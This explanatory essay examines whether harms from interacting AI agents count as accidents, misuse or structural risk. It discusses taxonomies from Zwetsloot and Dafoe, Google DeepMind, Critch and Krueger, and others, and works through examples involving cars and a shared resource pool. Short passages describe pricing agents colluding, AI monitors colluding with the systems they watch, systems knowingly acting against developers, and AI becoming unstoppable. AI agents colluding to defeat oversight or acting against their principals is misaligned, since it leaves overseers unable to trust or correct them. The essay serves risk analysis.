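# Are multi-agent AI failures accidents, misuse or structural risk?

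## The three categories and what makes a failure multi-agent

Writers on AI safety and policy often sort the potential harms of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risk. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. Structural risk is harm that comes from the incentives and environment in which actors interact, and changing one actor would not prevent it. The scheme took shape in 2019, when AI systems rarely acted on their own. Since then, developers have begun to deploy AI agents, which pursue goals with some autonomy and increasingly interact with other agents. A group of agents can do harm that no member would have done alone. Writers disagree about which of the three categories such a multi-agent failure belongs in, and some doubt that it belongs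 in any.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small driving experiment that illustrates the difficulty. The researchers gave two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 extra training, each on one country's road rules. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, the rule the researchers used for India. Both chose their actions from a vision model's written descriptions of traffic scenes. The pair failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

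Each specialised model did what its trainers had taught it to do, and nobody wanted to hold up an ambulance, which seems to rule out misuse. "Accident" is also an odd word for the failure, unless the two cars together count as the system that misbehaved. "Structural" seems to fit no better at first, because retraining either car to follow the other's rule would have sent both to the same side and probably cleared the road. The experiment is tiny and the researchers built the clash into it, so it doesn't show how often real vehicles would get in each other's way. It is still a good classification puzzle, and the answer depends on what the people who drew up the categories meant by each one.

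### Accidents and misuse before 2019

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the accident category its standard definition, which is unintended and harmful behaviour of a machine learning system that arises from poor design. The paper sorts accidents by where the designer went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that even a system that pursues it perfectly does harm. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check it often, so that the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Or the objective may be fine, but the system decides badly because its training data were poor or its model was too simple. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, disable its own vision so that it finds no mess, or try using a wet mop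 on an electrical outlet.

Amodei and colleagues discuss one robot throughout, and other agents appear mainly as parties whose interests the robot should not harm. But they also describe an accident more loosely, as a case where a designer had some task in mind and the system deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. This description doesn't specify how many robots a "system" may contain.

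In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) defined their scope more explicitly. They considered only scenarios in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. Among other things, they excluded "system-level threats that would come from the dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors", though they called these threats real and urgent. Their examples were competing groups that skimp on AI safety to get ahead, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. This was a year before anyone proposed a third category to cover such threats.

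The two-part division has lasted nonetheless. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on how to define the field, quotes Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, which names accidents and misuse and groups everything else under "other harmful consequences".

### The structural perspective

Allan Dafoe co-wrote the malicious-use study with 25 others. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) took up the matter that the study had set aside, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare. They kept the two existing categories and defined them in the way that later writers mostly follow. Misuse is unethical use by people, such as making a fake video for political disruption or fitting a drone with explosives. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and the typical example is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings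 and crashes.

They objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethics guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

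Both categories also focus on a single agent. People who think in terms of misuse ask how to change a malicious individual's motives or keep the technology out of that person's hands, while those who think in terms of accidents ask how to make an engineer more patient or more competent. In both cases, they hope that different behaviour by that one agent would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same whichever single agent changed. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

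This amounts to a counterfactual test of whether changing one person, one AI system or one safeguard would have prevented the harm. Much of the later argument about multi-agent failures is about how to apply this test.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to it. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and governments acting largely out of defensive motives and uncertainty ended up in a general war. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates what a structural cause is but isn't good evidence that such causes are common.

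They then distinguish two directions of influence. First, AI can change the structure in which people act. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to process surveillance data and find hidden missiles and submarines, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no autonomous weapons were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the plausibility of this scenario an open question.

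Structure can also shape what people do with AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a clear example of an accident. Later investigations, summarised by Zwetsloot and Dafoe in February 2019, found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

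The counterfactual test gives two answers for the Uber crash. If one team had left the brake on, the victim would probably have lived, so in that sense the crash was an accident (or negligence) for which someone identifiable was responsible. But the career and market pressures would have remained, and they would have pushed the same team, or another firm's, to take some other safety risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that what looks like a plain accident can have structural causes. They present structure as a perspective that should complement those of accident and misuse, and they don't ask the reader to reclassify the crash.

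### How a perspective became a category

People began almost at once to treat structural risk as a category rather than a perspective, and Dafoe contributed to this. His slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list "Structural Sources of Risk" as a third heading beside accidents and misuse. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, he called all three "lenses", though the heading above the passage lists three kinds of risk. The essay gives the example of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. Dafoe writes that it is hard to blame any one person or group for these, or to find a single agent whose behaviour we could have changed to avert them.

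Other papers treat structural risk as a category of risk, rather than only as a perspective for analysing risks. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together as risks that organisations must manage, with a footnote citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structural risks. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses the term in both senses. Its subtitle includes the phrase "a structural AI risk", while its text describes taking a structural risk perspective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks as one of four areas, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

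By early 2023, the loose definition of structural risk had begun to bother people who used the term. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws heavily on Zwetsloot's and Dafoe's work, Whittlestone and a co-author insist that structural risk is "first and foremost" a perspective. On this view, any risk can be looked at structurally, so one can ask how much the structural causes of a given risk matter, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it, but not what share of AI risk is structural. They accept that some risks arise mostly from structure, and that a few involve neither malice nor incompetence, as in scenarios where competent firms hand over more and more control to AI systems because their rivals are doing so. They also accept treating structural risk as a category, provided that people who do so admit its edges are vague.

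Their own treatment of the Uber crash shows how vague the categories are. They first wrote that one could also describe it well as an accident. A commenter objected that engineers who switch off a brake to look good have made a choice. One author replied, conceding that "can partly be described as an accident" would have been better. By then, that author had come to find the categories more confusing than helpful, and preferred to say that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all mixed together.

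People also disagree about what the words imply about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, when the danger may have been obvious and people ignored it. He argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Both were giving their own impressions, without survey evidence. But if people in the field disagree about which label excuses a company, the choice of label for a multi-agent failure will not be neutral.

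Some later writing uses "accident" more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for harm that people or AI systems cause without realising the consequences, and classes cases where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent as misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition covers both, since in both the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. A writer who says a failure was not an accident may therefore only be using the narrower definition.

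### What makes a failure multi-agent

Many failures involve several AI agents but are not caused by their interaction. If a company runs a thousand copies of a booking assistant that misreads dates, the same fault is repeated a thousand times. Hammond and colleagues, 44 researchers whose study the Cooperative AI Foundation published, do not count a risk if it could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This rule excludes the ordinary problem of getting one AI system to pursue the goal its developer intended, but includes the blocked emergency vehicle, because either car alone would have pulled over and left room.

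A multi-agent failure is a harmful outcome that arises from the interaction of several AI agents and would not arise in essentially the same way with one. The word "essentially" leaves room for judgement, and Hammond and colleagues use that room. Elsewhere they describe their subject more broadly, as risks that emerge among several agents, are qualitatively different there, or are merely much more challenging. A problem that is only harder with many agents can presumably occur with one. The strict definition is more useful for deciding whether multi-agent failures need a category, because inspecting agents one at a time could miss any failure that meets it.

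Within this scope, Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failure modes, based on whether people wanted the agents to cooperate or compete and how far the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together to reach it. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, as members of a team do. Two agents competing for one prize have opposed goals, even though each wants to win it. The two cars are an example of miscoordination, since both wanted a clear road. Either side of the road is safe if everyone drives on it, and the danger arises only when some drive on the left and others on the right. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate or doing so takes too many resources.

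Conflict requires agents whose goals differ but aren't completely opposed, as in most dealings between people or firms. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome in such a setting for which there is an available alternative that would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits usually meet this definition, and so does an overfished lake, even if the people fishing there have no dispute.

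Their everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. When one assistant does this, its user gains and other diners lose. That is unfair, but it need not be conflict in the defined sense, and a single system can cause it. When everybody's assistant does it, most users find the town fully booked on most evenings, and they could all do better if each assistant made one booking. This second case meets both the definition and the scope rule. Each assistant serves its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the principals end up worse off.

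Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents cooperate where people meant them to compete or to check one another. In the standard example, two shops let learning algorithms set their prices. Each algorithm finds by trial and error that profits are higher when neither undercuts the other, and customers pay more than they would under competition. This can happen without any developer intending it and without the algorithms exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work in which pricing algorithms sometimes learned to collude, though most such algorithms are simple compared with current AI systems. Collusion could also defeat safety schemes in which one AI system monitors another, because they work only if the monitor does not cooperate with the system it is watching.

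Greater capability should help with miscoordination but may make conflict and collusion worse. Those two failures come from agents pursuing their own side's interest, which more capable agents will do better. Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, such as private information and feedback loops, that can contribute to any of the three failures.

These modes describe what happened between the agents, but they don't determine how to classify the resulting harm. Conflict looks most like structural risk, since the harm comes from the agents' incentives. Miscoordination looks more like a design error that spans two products. Collusion could be structural risk, a design error, or misuse if a seller picks a pricing algorithm because it will collude.

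### Two senses of "agent"

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "agent". Hammond and colleagues mostly mean AI agents, though they also mention humans and corporations as other kinds of intelligent agent. Among AI systems, they reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed ones, but admit that the line is not always clear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean any actor whose behaviour makes a difference. They take the word from social science, where "agency" is contrasted with "structure", and the single agents in their argument, an engineer and a malicious individual, are both human. Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk covers people, organisations and AI systems together.

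A case can be multi-agent in one sense but not the other. When two companies cut safety testing to release their models first, several agents in the wide sense are interacting, but their models may never interact. This is a structural risk by anyone's definition, but not a multi-agent failure under the scope rule. If one company runs both cars in the driving experiment, two AI agents are interacting, but the company is the only agent in the wide sense, and it could quickly fix the problem by picking one rule of the road.

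The claim that no single agent could have prevented a failure depends on who counts as an agent. It may be true of every AI agent in a group but false of the company that deployed them all. If each agent belongs to a different company, it may be true of the companies as well. If the counterfactual test is applied only to the AI agents, many failures will be classified as structural risk that would count as somebody's ordinary mistake if the test also covered the agents' principals.

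### Four views

Writers on AI risk classify multi-agent failures in four ways. Some place them under structural risk, arguing that the harm comes from how agents' incentives and environments fit together and would persist even if any one agent were fixed. Others treat the interacting agents as one larger system and call the failure an accident of that system. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the published literature, similarly files "multi-agent risks" in its domain for the safety and failures of AI systems. A third group holds that "multi-agent" describes how a harm comes about rather than its cause, so these failures can be accidents, misuse or structural risk. A fourth group thinks that the three categories were made for harms centred on one AI system, and that failures of interaction need their own category.

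## The view that multi-agent failures are structural risk

People who class multi-agent failures as structural risk regard two features as typical of that category. First, ten AI agents may do serious harm together even though an engineer who examines them one at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them. Second, changing one agent may not prevent the harm, because the other nine carry on as before.

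### Google DeepMind's definition

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe wrote with 28 colleagues, comes closest to building this view into a taxonomy. The paper sorts risks into four areas by the countermeasures that work against them. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes such harm unknowingly, through a short sequence of outputs. Structural risks are harms from "multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems". A harm belongs in this area only if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

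Misalignment and mistakes together roughly make up what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents. The structural definition keeps their idea that changing any single agent would not remove the risk, and it explicitly adds AI systems to the list of agents. Ten trading programs owned by ten firms could therefore pose a structural risk through their interactions with each other, as well as through the firms' actions.

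Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. They count a system as knowing about a harm if the reason for the harm is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not state that reason. Examining the model is then enough to detect misalignment, at least for given inputs, but detecting misuse, mistakes or structural risks also requires looking at how people have deployed it. This supports the structural view. If a failure appears only when several agents interact, and examining any one model would not reveal it, it is hard to call it misalignment in this sense.

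A footnote applies the scheme to earlier work, stating that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment" would be "primarily structural risks in our terminology". It refers to Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction and what technical work might prevent it. *ARCHES* describes the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and labels each case by the number of people, then the number of systems. One person delegating to one system is a single/single case, and many people delegating to many systems is a multi/multi case. An institution can count as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

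Critch and Krueger argue that single/single cases, in which one AI system serves one user, will not stay that way for long. Once a powerful system works, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals have good reason to build their own version. Research that makes one system serve one user would then leave much of the problem unsolved, because systems that each serve their users well could still interact badly. Critch and Krueger compare this to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms controlled by competing parties. They also give the optimistic view that people will manage to coordinate by ordinary means, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage.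 They do not try to settle which view is right, but they recommend preparing for the worse case.

Shah and colleagues hedge their footnote with "most" and "primarily", and it covers only multi/multi cases. Their longer discussion of structural risks is mostly about slow changes in human society, and none of its examples involves AI agents getting in each other's way within minutes. For individuals, they mention AI entertainment and companions that distract people from real relationships, the loss of a sense of achievement as AI does more of the work, and uncertainty about what to trust. For societies, they mention AI systems that take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control, strains on democracy from misinformation and inequality, and surveillance that keeps dictatorships in power. A society could also lock in its values if everyone relied on the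 same AI assistant for moral decisions. Conscious AI systems, if they ever existed, would raise the question of how people ought to treat them. The global example is that AI could upset the balance between attack and defence by making deniable attacks easier.

In that discussion, Shah and colleagues add slowness to the definition of a structural risk. Its cause must extend over a long enough time that people could, in principle, counteract it. A mistake must happen quickly enough that the social context stays roughly constant. The flash crash is hard to classify under these definitions. If changing one program would not have prevented it, it was structural by the paper's first definition, but it was far too quick to be structural by the later one. It was as quick as a mistake, but the paper defines a mistake as something that one AI system does.

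This isn't a contradiction, since the paper warns that its four areas overlap and leave gaps. But anyone who uses it to support a structural view of fast multi-agent failures has to drop the condition about time. They lose little by dropping it, because the condition serves to separate structural risks from mistakes, and asking whether a single change would have prevented the harm can usually do the same.

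### A shared pool

An example shows how this counterfactual test works. Suppose ten AI agents, each working for a different company, draw on a common pool that renews itself by 100 units a day. Each agent takes 12 units a day, so the pool shrinks by 20 units a day and a reserve of 1,000 units lasts 50 days. If one agent stops, the other nine still take 108 units a day, and the reserve runs out after 125 days. No single agent could have saved the pool, so the failure is structural. If the companies value a lasting supply more than a short burst, the failure is also a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because everyone would do better if each agent took 10 units a day.

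The result depends on the exact numbers. If each agent takes 11 units, the total is 110 and the pool still empties, but any one agent could prevent this by stopping, because the other nine take only 99. The companies' incentives are the same and the agents behave almost identically, yet the failure no longer counts as structural under the test.

In general, one agent's departure is enough to save the pool if the daily excess is no larger than what that agent takes. With *n* equal agents and a renewal of *R* units, the pool fails when each takes more than *R*/*n*, and one departure saves it as long as each takes no more than *R*/(*n* − 1). If *R* is 100, that range is 10 to about 11.1 units for ten agents and 1 to about 1.01 for a hundred. The larger the group, the less likely the outcome is to depend on any one member. This is a good argument for the structural view if very large numbers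 of agents come to share the same resources.

It also explains why cases with two parties fit the view badly. Retraining either car in the driving experiment would probably have cleared the road. Critch and Krueger imagine a far more dangerous case with the same structure, which they call uncoordinated development. One group deploys a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, which the system finds and uses to acquire that ability, and the system becomes unstoppable. Critch and Krueger suggest that neither group was solely responsible, but this particular disaster would not have happened if either group had held back. Taken literally, the test includes failures that have more causes than they need and excludes those in which every cause was necessary.

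The test gives a different result in three variations of the pool. In the first, nine agents take 9 units each and one takes 30, for a total of 111. Cutting the heaviest agent to 9 lowers the total to 90, which is safe. Stopping one of the others instead leaves 102, which is still too much. One agent now causes the failure, and the classification depends on why it took so much. The failure is misuse if the agent's user wanted to starve the other agents, misalignment if the agent knowingly exceeded its developer's limits, and a mistake if it misread a meter.

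In the next variant, every agent again takes 12 units, but all ten are copies of one model. If the developer retrains the model once so that each copy takes 10, the total falls to 100, which matches the daily renewal. In the third variant, the agents run on different models but draw through a single platform. If the platform caps each agent's daily withdrawal at 10, the total is again 100. In all three variants, one change is enough to prevent the failure, so it is not structural under the test, even though the agents still interact through the pool.

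A defender of the structural view can answer that the cap changes the structure, because it alters the rules for everybody. This answer has some merit. A government could end the overfishing of a lake with a single quota, yet overfishing is a standard example of a problem that nobody fishing there can solve alone. If every problem that one new rule could fix were treated as a missing safeguard, few risks would count as structural. The answer is less convincing if the platform's owner could easily have imposed the cap at any time but never thought of it, because the empty pool then looks more like one company's oversight.

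The structural result returns when control over the agents is divided. If two platforms draw on the same pool with five agents each, and only one platform imposes the cap, the agents take 50 units through one and 60 through the other, and the pool empties. The same happens with five copies each of two models if only one developer retrains. It may be more useful to ask how many independent parties would have to act than whether one would be enough. With two platforms, both would have to impose the cap. With ten separate companies, two would be enough if they withdrew completely, since the other eight agents take 96 units. If each company cuts its take only to 10 units, all ten have to do it.

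Being able to prevent a harm is also different from being at fault for it. A diagram in Google DeepMind's paper summarises structural risks as harms "where no single agent is at fault", but the paper's written definition is about prevention. A platform owner who could have prevented a shortage might not be to blame for it if they had no reason to expect it. Ten companies that knew about the shortage might all be partly to blame, even though none could have prevented it alone.

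### Copies of one model

Whether a single change is enough for ten copies depends on whether they are ten systems or one. Critch and Krueger count AI programs as separate systems if they run on physically or virtually separate units, each with fast connections between its own sensors, processors and actuators but relatively slow connections to the others. By this rule, ten copies that run separately are ten systems. They accept that it can also be useful to view a group as one composite system, but warn that treating the group as a single agent hides the problems of dividing responsibilities between the units and balancing each unit's freedom against the working of the whole.

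Shah and colleagues imply a different count. If misalignment is a property of the model, all ten copies share it, and a developer who changes "one system's alignment" changes all ten. They also describe mistakes that a single AI system could make when it breaks a problem into nested sub-problems. When the system works on a small part, it may not know the overall goals, and when it combines the partial answers, it may not know how it reached them. Shah and colleagues compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where senior managers took low-level concerns too lightly. If a developer gave each sub-problem to a separate agent, the same breakdown could count as a multi-agent failure.

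Counting running copies helps explain how the pool ran dry, because each copy draws its own 12 units. Who could have prevented it depends on who controls the model. If the developer runs every copy on its own servers, it can change them all by retraining the model once. But the developer may have sold copies to ten companies that each decide whether to install the new version. A company that installs it gets 10 units a day instead of 12, so each has a reason to leave the reduction to the others. For the purposes of the test, the copies then behave like ten systems, even though they have the same origin.

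Copies of a model also tend to fail together, for reasons unrelated to competition. *Scaling sameness*, an article from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, describes how one malicious prompt or unusual situation can cause errors in all the agents that share a model. If the agents are supposed to check each other's work, they all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and the person in charge believes that several checks have succeeded.

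Ten wrong answers from one faulty model are not in themselves a multi-agent failure. The false reassurance is closer to one, because it arises only when several agents seem to confirm each other. But it doesn't look structural, since nobody's incentives produced it and whoever set up the checks could have used a different model for some of them.

One of Google DeepMind's own examples of structural risk raises the same difficulty. If everyone relies on a single AI assistant for moral decisions, its developer could change everyone's advice at once by changing that one system. But people would then depend on the new advice just as heavily, and one product would still be shaping a whole society's values. The danger of lock-in would remain, though the values locked in would be different.

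### Agents that serve one principal

Structural risk began as an idea about people, such as the governments and engineers in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which restates their three definitions, describes structural risk as harm that an AI system causes by shaping the broader environment. On this account, AI changes the conditions and people respond to them. Critics of the structural view can object that AI agents count as actors only if they too have something to gain or lose from each other's choices.

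Often the agents' interests don't conflict. Suppose all ten agents in the original pool belong to one company, which wants the pool to last. Nobody gains when one agent draws more than another, so this is miscoordination, not conflict. The company can solve the problem with better instructions, as could a single owner of both cars in the driving experiment. According to this objection, people who call the failure structural have merely switched from one meaning of "agent" to the other.

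Critch and Krueger's own classification partly supports the objection. They expect that large numbers of machines could fail to coordinate, even when all the machines serve a single person or institution, and could then produce pollution or consume too much energy. They say this could be "unrecognized misalignment", their term for cases in which developers do not realise that a powerful technology is incompatible with human survival. They therefore trace the harm to something one developer failed to notice rather than to conflicting incentives.

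They even classify a war between AI systems by what the developers knew and wanted, so the same fighting can fall under several headings. If the developers were themselves at war, the disaster counts as uncoordinated development, or as voluntary deployment if one side realised that its own part would make the war unsurvivable. If the war took the developers by surprise, one possible label is unrecognised misalignment. Google DeepMind's footnote doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns only cases with many people and many systems.

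### Pressures that do not depend on the parties

Supporters of the structural view can reply that interaction creates its own incentives and pressures, whoever the parties are. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* defines structural risk broadly enough to allow for this, since its definition does not require the actors to be human. It traces such risks to interactions between the components of a surrounding system, and gives as an example the rules that govern actors' incentives.

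Critch developed a similar idea in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post tells several stories in which humanity dies out as a result of AI although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that in such cases roles such as producer and consumer explain the important decisions better than the identities of particular agents do. Someone trying to understand such a failure would look more at whether the market has monopolies and whether firms are likely to capture their regulators than at what any one firm did.

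The stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence that it describes real AI systems. The pool example does show that pressure may build up among agents with no conflicting interests. Suppose that one company owns all ten agents and wants each to have enough units to finish its work. It programs every agent to take one more unit than the day before whenever the pool shrank the previous day. On the first day, nine agents take 10 units each and the tenth takes 11 because it has an unusually large job. The total is 101, so the pool shrinks slightly. Every agent then takes one more unit on the second day, which brings the total to 111, and another on the third, which brings it to 121. No agent benefits from another's failure, but each agent's hoarding causes the others to hoard more.

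If the counterfactual test is applied literally, the agent with the large job is to blame, because the pool would not have shrunk without its extra unit. The result also depends on the day. If that agent stops on the second day, the others take 99 units and the pool begins to recover, but if it stops on the third day, the others take 108, and by then no single agent can stop the decline.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy fits this case better. The extra unit corresponds to whatever set the snow moving, and the company's rule to what made the slope steep. If the large job had not come up that day, another probably would have later, for the same agent or a different one.

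The test therefore needs to specify whether the other agents' behaviour stays fixed when one agent changes. The calculations for the original pool assumed that it does, but some results change if the others respond. In the variant with one heavy user, cutting its use from 30 units to 9 left 10 units to spare. If the other nine companies see the surplus and raise their agents' use from 9 units to 11, the total becomes 108 and the pool shrinks again. Google DeepMind's definition doesn't specify which version applies. Critch's processes are robust only in the version where others respond, because they depend on another agent stepping into the vacant role. Using that version requires someone to predict the responses, and two careful people may predict them differently.

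The reply partly answers the objection. Agents that serve one principal can push each other into a harmful pattern that nobody intended, so it is reasonable to call the mechanism structural. But the company wrote the hoarding rule and can replace it for all ten agents at once, so it could have stopped the decline on the third day, when no agent could have done so alone.

The structural view is most convincing when the agents have many principals and no developer, platform or regulator can bind them all. Such cases will become common if Critch and Krueger are right that powerful systems soon acquire more owners and more rivals. Their argument from the incentives of developers and buyers seems plausible, but it was a forecast.

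### Races between firms and states

Another argument for a similar classification starts from competition. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) named four sources of catastrophic risk and called one of them, the "AI race", "environmental/structural". Competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe AI systems or hand over control to them, even though this is in nobody's best interest. The other three sources are malicious use, which is an intentional cause, organisational risks, which are accidental, and rogue AIs, which people cannot control and which are an internal cause. Organisational risks include accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them.

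The race is like the pool with ten owners. A company that slows down to test its systems may lose ground to its rivals, who may carry on as before. Testing makes the company's own products safer but does little to reduce the overall danger.

However, most of the competitors in this account are human institutions. Armed forces feel pressure to develop autonomous weapons, and companies have incentives to automate jobs and put profits before safety. Their AI systems might never interact, so the result would not necessarily be a multi-agent failure. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to describing such failures when they discuss automated warfare, in which accidents could escalate out of control before people have time to intervene.

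They come closest when they discuss evolutionary pressures. They suggest that natural selection among AI systems may lead to selfish traits, because if systems compete and the more successful ones spread, traits that help a system compete will spread too, whether or not any developer wanted them. A developer who built an unselfish system might see other systems displace it. Here the AI systems themselves are the competitors, and no single developer can remove the pressure. This supports classing at least one kind of multi-agent failure as structural risk, though a speculative and long-term one. A case where a company's own agents drain its own resource pool would fit better under organisational risks.

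Taxonomies that use the word "systemic" support this view more loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes systemic risks as ones that emerge from collective dynamics and don't require any single AI system to behave badly. This is close to Google DeepMind's definition but lacks the counterfactual test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has a separate heading for "risk amplifiers", which make every category of risk more likely and more severe. They include races between developers and accidents caused by unexpected interactions between complex systems. A multi-agent failure could go under either heading.

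The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Millions of agents that overloaded a country's power supply might qualify as a systemic risk, but ten agents that emptied a small pool probably would not. Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk depends on who could have prevented the harm rather than on how widely people use AI, so a failure can be structural without being systemic. The report's categories can overlap, as can those in Google DeepMind's paper.

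### Kilian's wider category

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) extends the structural category well beyond these definitions. It defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider system of people, organisations and technology. These dynamics include incentives, power imbalances and feedback loops. Kilian takes two classes from the governance researcher Sam Clarke, AI risks with structural causes and non-AI risks that AI partly causes, and adds feedback loops as a third.

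The first class, "antecedent structural causes", covers conditions in society that come before the more direct AI hazard. One example is software developers' custom of publishing their work openly. A state might build an openly available model into its defence systems without knowing that the model has a critical flaw, which could then affect other countries whose networks connect to those systems. Kilian also includes in this class a company that releases an unsafe model early because it fears its competitors.

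In the second class, "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and society changes in response. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that choose content on social media, which may gradually make users' preferences more extreme and more predictable. Another example is AI that weakens deterrence by helping states find hidden nuclear weapons.

Feedback loops connect the two directions. Companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead, governments invest more in AI for national security, and the public money speeds up the commercial race. Kilian traces a similar loop between China and the United States. Chinese policy removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. American restrictions on chip exports then encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip production. Kilian concedes that such cases are hard to classify, since each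 event in a loop is both a cause and an effect.

In one of Kilian's scenarios, a government facing widespread disinformation deploys autonomous AI agents to spread its own messages or attack hostile systems. The growing instability then encourages it to adopt untested models more quickly. An agent that could copy itself and adapt might spread far beyond its target, as the NotPetya computer worm did in 2017. Kilian acknowledges that AI capabilities were still limited at the time, so the scenario was a warning about where research was heading.

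For multi-agent failures, the most useful part of this framework is that it counts trust and power as driving forces alongside incentives. All three can operate at any level from individuals to the whole world. The objection about agents with a single principal rested on the assumption that a structural failure requires conflicting incentives. The ten hoarding agents had no conflicting incentives, but each responded to signs that the supply was unreliable, and its response made the supply less reliable for the others. This is the kind of feedback loop Kilian has in mind, though Kilian's own examples are loops between companies and states.

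The disadvantage is that the category becomes very broad. Kilian's example of an antecedent AI system cause is using an AI system to design a bioweapon, which is a textbook case of misuse. Kilian also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings and, citing Clarke, that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. If nearly every AI risk is partly structural, then multi-agent failures are too, but the label does little to distinguish them from other AI risks. Kilian's definition has no counterfactual test, so it could cover every version of the pool, including those that one retraining or one cap would have saved.

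## The view that multi-agent failures are accidents of a larger system

Another way to classify a multi-agent failure is to treat the connected agents as one large system and say that this system had an accident. Nobody then has to find a faulty agent or a harmful incentive. The argument goes as follows:

- An accident is harmful behaviour of a system that its makers or users did not intend.
- A group of connected agents is a system.
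- The people who made and used the group did not intend the harm.
- The harm was therefore an accident.

The driving experiment fits this argument well. Both cars followed the rules they had learned, but together they blocked the emergency vehicle, an outcome nobody wanted.

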